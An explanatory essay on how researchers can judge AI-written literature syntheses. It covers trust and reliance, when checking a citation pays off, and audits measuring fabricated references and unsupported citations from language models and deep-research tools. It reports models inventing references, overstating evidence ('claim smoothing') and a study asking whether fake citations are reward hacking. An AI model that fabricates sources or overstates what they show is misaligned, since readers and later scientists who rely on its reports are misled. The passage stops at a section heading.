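# Can researchers calibrate trust in AI literature synthesis without seeing the sources?

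## What does it mean to calibrate trust in an AI literature synthesis?

An AI literature synthesis is an AI-written summary of several research works, usually with citations. Calibrating trust in it means matching a reader's confidence to the share of its claims that are correct. Scientists ask for these summaries when they enter an unfamiliar field, draft the background of a paper or want to know whether somebody has already run an experiment. Many readers never open the cited works, and some cannot because of paywalls, so they need another way to judge how much of the summary to believe.

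### What the tools return

The simplest tool is a chatbot that answers without looking anything up. Its large language model (LLM), a program trained to continue text, generates a reply from patterns learned in training. On request, it also lists references, but it generates them in the same way, so a well-formed citation doesn't show that the system consulted the work or that the work exists. General-purpose systems often cite irrelevant papers or invent sources, according to *Now in Nature* (2026), an announcement from Ai2, the research institute that helped build a more specialised tool, OpenScholar.

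OpenScholar is a retrieval-augmented research assistant. It searches 45 million open-access papers for passages relevant to a question and uses them to write an answer with citations, instead of relying on the model's memory alone. A reader can reasonably expect the documents behind the answer to exist, but can be less certain that the passages support everything in it or that the collection included the right papers. OpenScholar's developers caution that systems of this type cannot fully automate literature synthesis (Nature Asia, 2026).

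A deep-research tool plans and runs many searches, reads the results and writes a long cited report. *Deep Research*, a survey of the technique by Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), divides the work into four components. Query planning splits the question into smaller ones. Information acquisition sends these to search engines and other tools and filters the results. Memory management stores, updates and prunes the intermediate findings, and answer generation turns the remaining findings into a report. The system cycles through these steps, so an early finding can prompt a later search, whereas standard retrieval-augmented generation follows a fixed sequence. ChatGPT has a deep-research mode, and *Deep Research Max* (Haas and Tadepalli, 2026) describes Google's current agents, which work across the web or a customer's own sources.

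OpenAI's help page *Deep research in ChatGPT* lists what users get besides the text of the report, including a research plan they can edit beforehand, citations or links, a section of sources used, and an activity history of how the research progressed. The activity history could serve as a partial retrieval log, which would record the queries, the works they returned, and what the tool read and discarded. These features don't establish whether a given sentence is right, and a longer report has more sentences that could be wrong.

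### Trust and reliance

Trust is a belief about how reliable a tool or a claim is. Reliance is how the reader then acts, by accepting, checking or rejecting the output. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, and they explain why trust does not always lead to reliance. For example, an operator may trust a machine but lack the time to engage it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that people also rely on AI to save time or reduce workload, so a scientist close to a deadline may paste in a paragraph that she half doubts.

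A survey in which scientists rate a tool as trustworthy is therefore weak evidence that they use it well. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on people who make decisions with AI advice and concluded that trust ratings do not necessarily show whether people rely on the advice appropriately. Twenty of the experiments had lay participants, which leaves open how specialists behave in their own field.

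Overreliance is accepting incorrect output, and underreliance is rejecting correct output. Lee and See give examples of both from older automation. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when its navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost their benefits. A researcher who relies too much on a literature synthesis can put a false claim into a manuscript, while one who relies on it too little can discard a true claim or spend an afternoon searching for papers that the tool had already found.

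Underreliance gets less attention than overreliance, although *The Decision to Verify* (2026) argues that it can be just as harmful. Of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review, 13 measured overreliance and only 8 measured underreliance. Underreliance may even be the more common error in some settings. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answering questions with AI help missed 3.9% of the opportunities to benefit from it, and wrong advice misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out correct. The two percentages have different denominators, and a question-answering game differs from a literature search, so the comparison is only suggestive.

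Overall accuracy can hide both errors. Someone who accepts everything from a tool that is right 95% of the time will also be right 95% of the time, without exercising any judgement. Raees and Papangelis therefore prefer to define appropriate reliance more strictly, as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly.

### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose that a synthesis contains 100 claims and that the cited sources support 70 of them. (Measured support rates vary; 70 is a round number for the arithmetic.) A reader who gives every claim 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated. One common measure of such judgements is the Brier score, the average squared distance between the confidence and the outcome, where a supported claim counts as 1 and an unsupported claim as 0. Lower is better. Here the score is

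(70 × 0.3² + 30 × 0.7²) / 100 = 0.21.

Full confidence in every claim would have scored 0.30. But the calibrated reader still doesn't know which 30 claims to drop, because they lack discrimination, the ability to tell correct claims from incorrect ones.

A second reader gives 90% confidence to 50 of the same claims, of which 45 are supported, and 50% confidence to the other 50, of which 25 are supported. She is also perfectly calibrated, but her Brier score is 0.17, and she can act on her judgement. If she deletes the 50 doubtful claims, the error rate falls from 30% to 10%, but she also loses 25 of the 70 supported claims.

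Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, describe the same trade-off in language models' confidence in their own answers. They measure discrimination by the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer carries higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect, and ties count half). They find values of about 0.70 to 0.85 across published methods for factual questions. The second reader above would score 0.74. In their simulation, a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 had to discard 52% of its valid answers to reduce its error rate from 25% to 5%. These percentages will not carry over to a cited report, because they come from short factual questions that a model answers without search, but the trade-off will apply to any confidence signal that separates good claims from bad ones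 imperfectly.

A model's confidence is also different from a reader's confidence in the model. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) compared the two and found gaps in both calibration and discrimination, with people's confidence generally less well calibrated. A tool could therefore have a usable internal confidence signal that never reaches the reader.

Lee and See add a requirement they call specificity, which is that trust should attach to particular functions of a system and not only to the system as a whole. This matters for literature tools because a tool may be dependable at one part of the job and poor at another.

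### Three questions and five levels of access

A reader of a synthesis has to ask whether each cited work exists, whether it supports the claim attached to it, and what relevant work the synthesis omits. A citation to a work that does not exist is a fabricated reference. A claim is faithful if it matches its source in content, scope and strength. Omission depends on the search and is usually measured by search sensitivity, the share of all relevant studies that the search finds.

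An AI literature synthesis can be reliable in one respect but not in another. Every reference in a report can be real while half the claims overstate their sources, and a report with no misstatements can still mislead by citing only the studies that found an effect. Benchmarks increasingly grade these qualities separately. *DRACO* (2026), a set of 100 deep-research tasks built from requests to the search company Perplexity, averages 39.3 grading criteria per task, including 20.5 for factual accuracy, 8.6 for the breadth and depth of the analysis, and 4.8 for citations. A single overall score for a tool combines all of these qualities.

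How far a reader can get with the first two questions depends on how much of the source is in view.

| What the reader can see | Does the work exist? | Does it support the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| No citation | Nothing to look up | Only the reader's own knowledge helps |
| Citation only | A catalogue search usually settles it | The title may expose a gross mismatch |
| Abstract | Settled, if it comes from the publisher or an index | Often clear for the main finding, seldom for details and caveats |
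| Quoted passage | Settled, if the reader can trace the passage | Clear for the wording, less so for conditions stated elsewhere in the paper |
| Full text | Settled | Clear, within the limits of the reader's expertise |

Existing products give readers different levels of access to sources. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) note that search tools such as Perplexity and Google link to the full source, while Elicit, a research assistant, shows retrieved passages next to its answers. Some systems offer an LLM's explanation of why the source supports the claim. This explanation is itself generated text and could be wrong in the same way as the claim, so it doesn't count as access to the source.

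The table has no column for missing work because access to the cited papers does little to reveal it. Someone who reads all forty references in full may notice that they cite a paper the synthesis left out, but the best evidence of omissions comes from how the tool searched.

### When a check is worth its cost

Checks take time, and nobody can check everything. Let *p* be the chance that a claim is wrong, *d* the chance that a check would find the error, *L* the loss if the error gets through, and *c* the cost of the check. Without a check the expected loss is *p* × *L*. With one, the reader pays *c* and still bears the errors that the check misses, *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L*. The check is worth making when

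*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) builds a formal model around a quantity of this form. In the model, a worker hands a task to an AI system and decides how much effort to put into verifying the result. Each additional unit of effort adds less to the chance of detecting an error and is more burdensome than the last. So checking the abstract can be worthwhile even when reading the full paper is not.

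Suppose a claim that a certain reagent stays stable for a month at room temperature has a probability *p* = 0.3 of being false. Reading the cited paper takes an hour and would expose an error 80% of the time. A researcher planning a long experiment based on the claim would lose 1,000 hours if it were false, so reading the paper would save her an expected 0.3 × 0.8 × 1,000 = 240 hours. Her colleague wants the claim for a lab meeting slide, where a mistake would take half an hour to correct. Reading the paper would save him an expected seven minutes or so, so he should skip it.

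Neither researcher needs a precise estimate of *p*. The first should read the paper even if the tool is wrong only once in 500 claims, and no value of *p* would make the check worthwhile for her colleague. Calibration and discrimination matter most between these extremes. Suppose that each of the 100 claims from the earlier example takes 20 minutes to check, with the same four-in-five chance of catching an error, and that each uncaught error wastes two hours. Checking a claim is then worthwhile if *p* is above about 0.21. A reader who gives every claim a 30% chance of being wrong checks them all and can expect to spend about 45 hours, including the time lost to errors that slip through. A reader who can sort the claims checks only the doubtful half, which brings the expected total down to about 37 hours. Checking nothing would waste an expected 60 hours.

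The rule leaves out a third option, dropping the claim. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes this option in its analysis of AI agents that act on stored information. In its example, an agent may use a stored address unchecked to ship printed documents, but should confirm it before shipping something valuable, and should decline to ship if confirmation fails. A check has value only if its result could change what happens next, and it may not when the check is unreliable and the stakes are very high. Suppose the first researcher, reading the paper, would misjudge the claim one time in five, whether it is true or false. Even after a reassuring result, the claim would still have about a 10% chance of being false, an expected loss of about 97 hours. If she could redesign the experiment in 50 hours so that it no longer needs the claim, she should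 do that without reading the paper, unless a better check is available, such as a stability test of her own.

The level of access largely determines *d*. A reader who has only a citation has almost no chance of discovering that the paper fails to support the claim. They can only use the claim or drop it, and that choice depends on *p*, which they have to estimate without the source.

It also matters whose loss *L* includes. In the model of Huang and colleagues, the worker bears the burden of verification while the institution has its own stake in errors, so even a perfectly rational worker can check less than the institution would want. A scientist who publishes an AI-assisted review is in a similar position, because some of the harm from its mistakes will fall on later readers.

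### Why scientists already rely on reviews they have not checked

Scientists have long believed summaries without reading their sources, and the philosopher John Hardwig gave a well-known defence of that kind of belief in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985). He considers a person B who has no evidence for a proposition but has good reasons to believe that another person, A, does. Hardwig argues that B's belief in the proposition is rational. B's reasons are evidence that A has carried out the inquiry needed to know, rather than evidence for the proposition itself.

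Hardwig applies this to researchers as well as lay people. Scientists repeat one another's experiments only when the result is important and something about it looks suspicious, and he observes that "most footnotes that cite references are appeals to authority." His main example is a particle-physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how a given number in it was obtained. If such work counts as knowledge, then either people can know things without having the evidence, or only the community as a whole knows them.

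Someone who cites a review article without opening the 150 papers behind it is in the same position as B. But Hardwig's argument doesn't justify believing every confident summary, because he insists that a chain of appeals to authority must end with someone who has the evidence. In an AI literature synthesis, the chain runs from the reader through the tool to the researchers who did the cited work. If a reference is fabricated, there are no such researchers. If the synthesis misrepresents a paper, the researchers exist, but their evidence is for a different claim. A chatbot's answer from memory may be true, but the reader has no reason to think that anyone investigated the question.

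Trust in human reviewers rests partly on their published methods. Raees and Papangelis, for example, list the two databases they searched, the dates and the keywords, and explain how they narrowed 729 results to 22 studies. A reader who has opened none of the 22 can still see that the review excludes preprints and anything from before 2018. Trust also rests on reputation. Hardwig notes that one can ask other experts who has done the best work in a field and whether it has drawn serious criticism. Reviewers are also accountable, because they sign their names, colleagues can challenge them in print, and being caught in fraud can end a career.

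These supports correspond roughly to the three bases of trust that Lee and See identify for machines: process (how the system works), performance (what it has achieved) and purpose (why its makers built it, and whether their aims fit the user's). Accountability fits least well, because it gives a person a reason to be honest but does not describe a motive. Lee and See also report that trust based on several of these tends to be stable, while trust based on only one is fragile.

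An AI tool would have to supply these supports or offer something in their place. A retrieval log is a fairly direct counterpart to published methods. Reputation would have to come from measured error rates, which go out of date when the company changes the model and often come from the company itself. For example, Perplexity's product came first on *DRACO*, a benchmark whose contact author is a Perplexity employee. The result may well be sound, but Hardwig considers an interest in the outcome a legitimate reason not to defer to an expert. Accountability is the hardest to replace, because software has no career to lose. It passes to the company that sells the tool or, more often, to the scientist who signs the manuscript, whose readers will assume that she has good reasons for what she cites.

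## How often do the cited works exist?

Tools that search the literature usually cite real works, but language models writing citations from memory often cite works that don't exist, at rates that vary enormously between models. Some of these invented citations have ended up in published papers, where researchers can count them on a large scale.

### Fabricated references in published papers

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four collections. Three hold preprints, which authors post before peer review: arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social science, law and the humanities). The fourth is PubMed Central, which holds biomedical journal articles; they sampled 10% of these at random.

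They extracted the title from each reference and searched for it in an index built from Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, which matched 95.1% of the references. Many of the rest were non-academic sources or titles that the software had misread, so they used a language model to discard the non-academic sources and correct the misread titles. This reduced the unmatched share to 1.54%. They then searched for the remaining titles in Google Scholar and accepted a reference if they found a clear match or several papers that cited the same title.

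Some real works fail even this search, because no index covers them or because the citing author garbled the title. The unmatched share was fairly stable before ChatGPT's release in late 2022 and then rose sharply, so Zhao and colleagues subtract the earlier rate and treat only the excess as hallucinated. This removes ordinary failures from the total but doesn't identify which references were invented. It also assumes that the rate of ordinary failures hasn't changed. If authors now cite more works that the indexes miss, such as very recent preprints, the excess will include some of them. But the matching rules are lenient about spelling and formatting, so the team considers its estimate a lower bound.

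By August 2025 the excess had reached 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN. That projects to 146,932 hallucinated citations for all of 2025. Most are in papers whose other references are fine. In PubMed Central, the share of papers with a small proportion of unmatched references (up to 10%) rose by 1.43 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.018 points. Readers therefore can't avoid the problem by skipping obviously careless papers.

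Screening catches only a minority of these references. On arXiv, the manuscripts that moderators reject have a hallucination rate 4.5 times that of the ones they accept, but Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of non-existent citations still get through. They also checked the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references, and found that 85.3% of the hallucinated references survived journal review and editing. If some of those references are real but unindexed works, this figure is too high, since editors have no reason to remove real works.

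### Why two audits of biomedicine disagree

A team led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University published a second audit, with much lower numbers, as a letter to *The Lancet* in May 2026. The share of papers with a fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025, and to one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026), which compares the two studies, reports that the audit found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers in total.

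Zhao's team counts references and the *Lancet* team counts papers, so their published rates are in different units. The PubMed Central sample averages about 51 references per paper, so an excess of 0.27% means roughly 1,390 fabricated references per 10,000 papers. Affected papers in the *Lancet* audit had an average of 1.44 fabricated references. If that average held every year, there were about 5 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in 2023, 31 in 2025 and 52 in early 2026.

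| | Zhao audit, PubMed Central sample | *Lancet* audit |
|---|---|---|
| References checked | All academic references in 374,807 papers | 97.1 million references with a PubMed identifier, in about 2.5 million papers |
| What counts as fabricated | The rise in untraceable titles since before 2023 | A reference whose identifier leads to a different work and whose title is untraceable |
| Published rate | 0.27% of references (August 2025) | One paper in 458 (2025) |
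| Fabricated references per 10,000 papers | About 1,390 | About 31 |

The two results for 2025 differ by a factor of more than 40, even though both teams studied biomedical papers from the same archive. Much of the gap probably comes from the references that the *Lancet* team left out. It checked only those with a PubMed identifier, a number PubMed assigns to each article it lists, and excluded the other 23%, according to HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026). An invented paper has no identifier of its own, so the team could count it only if a person or program had attached another paper's identifier to it. A typical paper in Zhao's sample would have about 12 references without an identifier. If about 1.2% of those were fabricated, they would account for nearly the whole difference. That rate is high, but below the 1.91% that Zhao's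 team found across all references on SSRN.

The standard of proof also differs. The *Lancet* team flagged individual references and checked a selection by hand. That check shows how many of the flagged references were fabricated but not how many fabrications the system missed, a limitation *Practical Neurology* noted. Zhao's team did not have to prove that any individual reference was fabricated.

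The gap is smaller when counting affected papers instead of references. Zhao and colleagues report that the share of papers with at least one hallucinated reference rose by 2 to 23 percentage points, depending on the collection. Even a 2-point rise is 200 papers in 10,000, about nine times the 22 in 10,000 that the *Lancet* audit found for 2025. Smaller audits found rates closer to the Zhao estimate. An audit of 56,000 published papers found invalid citations in 1.07% of them, and another found hallucinated references in 2.59% of papers at three computational linguistics conferences in 2025. Neither audit was of biomedical papers, so they can't settle which estimate is closer for biomedicine. It seems best to treat the *Lancet* count as a minimum and the Zhao estimate as a rough guide to the scale.

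Neither audit measures how often an AI tool invents a reference. Suppose that AI tools supply 5% of the references in a collection, that they fabricate 10% of those, and that authors remove half of the fabrications before publication. Then 0.25% of the published references will be fabricated, close to the figure for PubMed Central. The result would be the same if the tools supplied 1% of the references and fabricated half of them. The audits are useful to readers of published reviews, but someone reading a fresh AI synthesis that no author has corrected needs to know how often the tool fabricates references.

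### What models cite from memory

In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the models directly by removing one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asking the models to supply it without web search. They counted a reference as fabricated if its title appeared in none of four indexes. Across all 26 models, 55.4% of the responses were fabricated, compared with 35.3% for the five models first released in 2026.

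Overall fabrication rates ranged from 10.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 98.4% for the small model Ministral 3B. Claude Opus 4.8's rate was low partly because it declined to answer 52.1% of the time, and it fabricated 21.3% of the references it did give. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost always answered and fabricated 13.0%. Declining is better than fabricating when a model can't recall a source, but a reader who sees only the overall rate can't tell whether a model recalled more sources or declined more often.

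These passages may be harder than average. In 50 of the 69, the reference the researchers removed was a fabrication from a published paper, so they already knew the context could lead to one. The models seldom repeated these fabrications and usually made up different references.

Few published tests cover models released since mid-2026. One of them, *NitiBench+* (2026), tests 33 models on questions about Thai legislation and measures the share of citations that name a nonexistent law or section. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Terra invented only 0.2% of their citations when answering from memory. This is encouraging, but the result may not carry over to obscure papers, because a national statute book is far smaller than the scientific literature.

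When models could search in the same benchmark, all 13 proprietary models invented few or no citations. Some small models still invented a large share of theirs, including 19.2% for Qwen3-8B, because they rarely or never used the search tool. This is a good reason to check a tool's activity history for searches before trusting its reference list.

### What tools with search cite

Jeong (2026), in *OpenBioRQ*, gave three open-weight models access to ten biomedical databases and checked the 4,863 identifiers they cited. Only about 35 (0.7%) did not exist. The exception was GLM-5.1, with 15.3% nonexistent. Most of these were clinical trial registration numbers that it supplied from memory although it could have looked them up.

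Specialised products can do well too. In *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias*, reviewers verified all 47 citations from OpenEvidence, a medical tool that retrieves from curated databases. ChatGPT-4o fabricated 5 of its 33 citations (15%). However, a tool can lower its apparent fabrication rate by citing vaguely, and 21 of the 33 were general mentions of guidelines, with no bibliographic details to look up. Of the 12 specific references, 5 (42%) were fabricated.

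Tools may also fabricate more references when asked for longer lists. *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools* describes a test on four cardiology topics in which no tool fabricated references in lists of up to ten. When the researchers requested longer lists, ChatGPT-5 fabricated ten references (17%), all after the eleventh entry and nine of them in an emerging topic that called for 22 articles. The model may have run out of search results and filled the remaining places from memory.

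Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested web addresses, which most deep-research tools use as citations. They tried to open every address that ten systems had given in answer to 100 research questions. For 5% to 18% of the addresses, depending on the system, the server returned an error or did not respond. They then searched for these addresses in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. They classed an address as stale, meaning a real page that had since gone offline, if the archive had a copy, and as hallucinated if it did not. Between 3% and 13% of all addresses were classed as hallucinated.

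Rao and colleagues call these figures conservative lower bounds, which is doubtful because the archive is incomplete, and a real page that disappeared before anyone archived it will count as hallucinated. A bad address also doesn't mean the reference is fabricated, since it can appear with the correct title of a real paper. A working address can also open the wrong page.

Their comparison of system types is weaker than it looks because it includes only two deep-research tools, and Google's supplied almost three-quarters of the addresses from that group. The deep-research tools had a pooled hallucination rate of 10.7%, against 4.8% for models that run a simpler search. Google's tool averaged 113 addresses per question, of which 13.3% were hallucinated. OpenAI's averaged 41, of which 3.5% were hallucinated, a lower rate than that of the simpler systems as a group. The difference between the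 two tools' rates is larger than the difference between the pooled rates of the two types.

Other tests of deep-research tools from the same period also show large differences between products. *Deep Research Agents* (Wong, Ong and colleagues, 2026), an opinion article on medical uses, summarises a test in which Keplinger and colleagues had five tools write a dermatology review. About 95% of the references from OpenAI's tool were identifiable, and about 70% were correct in every detail. For Google's and Perplexity's tools, 47% to 50% of the references had fake authors or titles. That category includes real papers with the wrong authors, so the share of works that did not exist is lower. Wong and colleagues also ran OpenAI's tool on a question about cancer biomarkers and found no fabricated references, though one run is weak evidence. They conclude that the latest models have largely stopped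 blatant fabrication but still make subtler errors. The results from Jeong and *NitiBench+* are consistent with this, at least for capable models that do search. All of these deep-research tests used 2025 products, and the companies have since released stronger models.

### Checking existence by lookup

A work's existence is the only thing about a citation that a reader can usually check without reading anything. Most journal articles have a DOI (digital object identifier), a permanent code that leads to the article's page on the publisher's site. The reader can enter the DOI and compare the title, authors and year on that page with the citation. If there is no DOI, the reader can search for the exact title in Google Scholar, Crossref, OpenAlex or PubMed. None of this requires a subscription.

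A lookup takes perhaps a minute and will expose most fabricated references, so it is worth doing even when the chance of an error is small. At the 0.7% rate that Jeong found, a one-minute lookup saves time on average if relying on a non-existent paper would waste more than about two and a half hours. At the 21.3% rate for Claude Opus 4.8 answering from memory, the threshold is about five minutes.

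A failed lookup does not prove that a work is invented, because court opinions, older books, and articles in small or non-English journals are often missing from academic indexes. In Zhao's audit, 4.9% of references failed to match at the first attempt, many times the share found to be hallucinated in most collections. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), researchers checked 40,840 generated citations and could neither confirm nor rule out 35.4% of them. They did not call a legal case fabricated even when they found no match in a database of court records. In *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing education research, reviewers called a reference hallucinated only if repeated searches by hand had failed and the entry also contained false bibliographic details.

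Technical failures can also look like fabrication. Jeong's first count was more than ten times too high because the program treated temporary refusals by overloaded servers as missing records. Academic publishers often block automated requests, and in a second data set Rao and colleagues were blocked at 6.6% to 17.0% of addresses. When they reopened a sample of the blocked addresses in an ordinary browser, 99.7% belonged to working sites. A dead link may also mean that the paper has moved, so it helps to search for the title before concluding that the paper doesn't exist.

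A reference that leads to a real paper can still list the wrong authors. In the 26-model test, only 51.7% of references with a real title, a working identifier and named individual authors had a correct author list. The models typically got the first author right and made up the others. A title search will find these papers, which is enough for a reader who only wants to know whether the work exists. But a scientist who copies the reference into a manuscript will credit people who had nothing to do with the work, so she should take the full record from the index.

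Checking only that an identifier works, and not where it leads, gives even less assurance. In one of Jeong's examples, a model gave the efficacy of an mRNA vaccine and named the right trial, but the PubMed number it cited belongs to an ophthalmology study. An automatic check for a valid number would have missed the error, which a glance at the study's title would have exposed.

Fabricated references can also appear in search indexes. Google Scholar lists some works only because they appear in other papers' reference lists, and Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of such entries that they could not link to any real publication. Their procedure accepts a title that several papers cite, so it will miss some fabricated references. A reader who finds only a citation-based entry, with no publisher's page or abstract, should keep looking for evidence that the work exists.

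Software can look up a whole reference list, but current programs raise many false alarms. Badalova and Mayr ran five of them on 104 references from three documents, 71 sound and 33 fabricated or otherwise faulty. The most sensitive program, RefChecker, caught 32 of the 33 faulty references but also flagged 36 of the 71 sound ones. HalluCiteChecker flagged only 20 sound references but missed 15 faulty ones. The errors came partly from misread PDFs and gaps in the databases. At the same error rates, RefChecker would flag about 51 references in a list of 100 with one fabrication, including 50 real ones. The user would have to check about half the list by hand but could be fairly confident about the rest.

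Developers of an AI tool can run the check before the reader sees the report. Rao and colleagues gave three models a program that tests web addresses and let them correct their answers to 435 questions. The share of dead addresses fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, kept returning addresses that the program had already rejected, and 7.5% of the addresses in its final answers were still bad. Even with the three stronger models, the program could not classify 10% to 20% of the addresses, mostly because of paywalls, blocked requests and timeouts.

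## How often do the cited sources support the claims?

AI tools that search for sources cite real papers that don't support the claim much more often than they invent papers. For systems from 2025 and 2026, estimates of how many citations fail to support the claim range from about one in ten to more than half, partly because the systems differ and researchers count different things. AI summaries also tend to be broader or more certain than the studies they summarize.

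### Citation recall and citation precision

Citation recall is the share of claims needing a citation that are fully supported by their cited sources. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the claim they are attached to. Liu, Zhang and Liang measured both in a 2023 audit of AI search engines, in which human raters compared each statement with its sources.

citation recall = claims with full support from their cited sources / claims that need a citation

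citation precision = citations that support their claim / all citations

Take an invented paragraph with four claims and five citations, to papers A to E:

> Caffeine shortens reaction times in adults (A, B). The effect lasts about four hours (C, D). It is just as strong in people over 70 (E). Regular coffee drinkers benefit less.

Papers A and B report faster reactions. Paper C measured how long the effect lasts and found about four hours, but Paper D studied sleep. Paper E tested only students, so it can't support a claim about people over 70. The sentence about regular drinkers has no citation. Two of the four claims have full support, so citation recall is 2/4 = 50%. Three of the five citations (A, B and C) support their claims, so citation precision is 3/5 = 60%.

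A tool could raise its precision to 100% by deleting D and E, but half the claims would still lack support. It could also raise recall by attaching every paper it found to every claim, but the reader would have to work out which paper supports each claim.

Partial support complicates both measures. If paper C had tested only men, a strict grader would reject the claim about four hours, lowering recall to 25% and precision to 40%. A lenient grader would accept the claim, and both figures would stay the same. Neither measure shows whether a claim is true. Regular drinkers may well benefit less, and paper C may have got the duration wrong.

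### Working links to pages that lack the facts

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026), from a team at the consultancy PwC, is the largest recent comparison of models. The team had 14 models search the web and write cited reports on 130 questions from two existing benchmarks. A program split each report into sentences, matched them with their citations and fetched the cited pages. For each pair of sentence and citation, the program checked whether the link worked, and a language model judged separately whether the page was on the same topic as the sentence and whether it supported the facts in the sentence.

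| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Codex | 96.9% | 91.9% | 54.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.9% | 88.3% | 51.8% |
| Pixtral Large | 100.0% | 64.9% | 51.4% |
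| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.7% | 82.9% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8% | 60.6% | 34.3% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

Eleven of these are proprietary models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. More than 94% of their links work and more than 80% of the pages are relevant, but factual support ranges from 39% to 77%. A reader who clicks a few links and sees pages on the right topic will therefore learn little about whether those pages support the claims. The three open-weight models (Pixtral Large, Llama 4 Maverick and OSS-120B) often failed earlier, producing a cited report for only 17% to 40% of the questions.

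Newer or larger models did not reliably score higher, so a reader can't assume that an upgrade has improved the citations. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 23 points below Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.4 scored 11 points below GPT-5.2, and the small Claude Haiku 4.5 came second overall.

The factual-support score is close to citation precision, but several design choices probably lower it. The judge gives a zero if the page contradicts the facts, if it doesn't mention them, or if the judge is uncertain, so GPT-5.4's 47.7% doesn't mean that more than half its claims are false. When a citation comes at the end of a passage, the program also applies it to the uncited sentences before it, which may include the model's own remarks and transitions. The program also grades each citation alone, so if a sentence compares two drugs and cites one trial of each, both citations can fail even though together they support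 the comparison.

Automatic fetching adds errors, because the program may receive a login page or a cookie notice instead of the article a person would see. The relevance test used only the first 5,000 characters of each page, roughly the abstract and introduction of a journal article. If the factual test had the same limit, it would miss results reported further down. Onweller and colleagues calibrated the judge by reviewing 50 to 100 of its decisions by hand, but don't report how often the reviewers agreed with it.

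Each model may also have answered only 30 questions, rather than 130. The percentages of questions for which models produced a cited report include 83.3%, 93.3% and 96.7%, which match 25, 28 and 29 out of 30 but no whole number out of 130. Thirty questions would still yield hundreds of citations but cover fewer topics. The large gap between relevance and factual support would remain despite most of these problems, but the exact percentages, and the ranking of models a few points apart, are much less reliable.

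### Does more searching make citations worse?

Onweller and colleagues also varied the limit on an agent's tool calls, such as searches and page visits. When the limit rose from 2 to 150, factual support fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Scores for links and relevance stayed above 92% throughout. The team attributes the drop to information overload, in which models mix up facts when they have to combine many sources.

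Claude Opus 4.6 got worse fairly steadily up to 50 calls and then levelled off. GPT-5.4 lost 33 points between 2 and 10 calls, changed little between 30 and 100, and then lost another 20 points by 150. Gradual overload would not obviously produce that pattern.

Small samples might explain the scores at two calls. The published tables give percentages without counts, but GPT-5.4's score could come from as few as 14 citations, 11 of them supported. A sample that small is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 52% to 92%. Claude Opus 4.6's score could come from as few as five citations.

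The reports also change as the search gets longer. An agent that makes two calls can do little more than restate the main facts on the pages it found, while a longer search encourages more detailed and ambitious claims. The number of supported claims may rise while their share falls. For GPT-5.4, the scores would be consistent with 11 supported citations out of 14 at two calls and 20 out of 120 at 150 calls. The reader would then get nearly twice as many supported claims, but would have to pick them out from 100 unsupported ones.

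*Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) provides some evidence against a general overload effect. The study measured how far reports overstate their evidence. Systems that cited more documents tended to overstate more, but within a single system the correlation was close to zero (0.03). The study didn't measure missing facts or control the number of tool calls, so the two results can both be right. A longer search is no reason to trust the individual claims more, but the 62-point drop is too uncertain to plan around.

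### Checking every claim against every source

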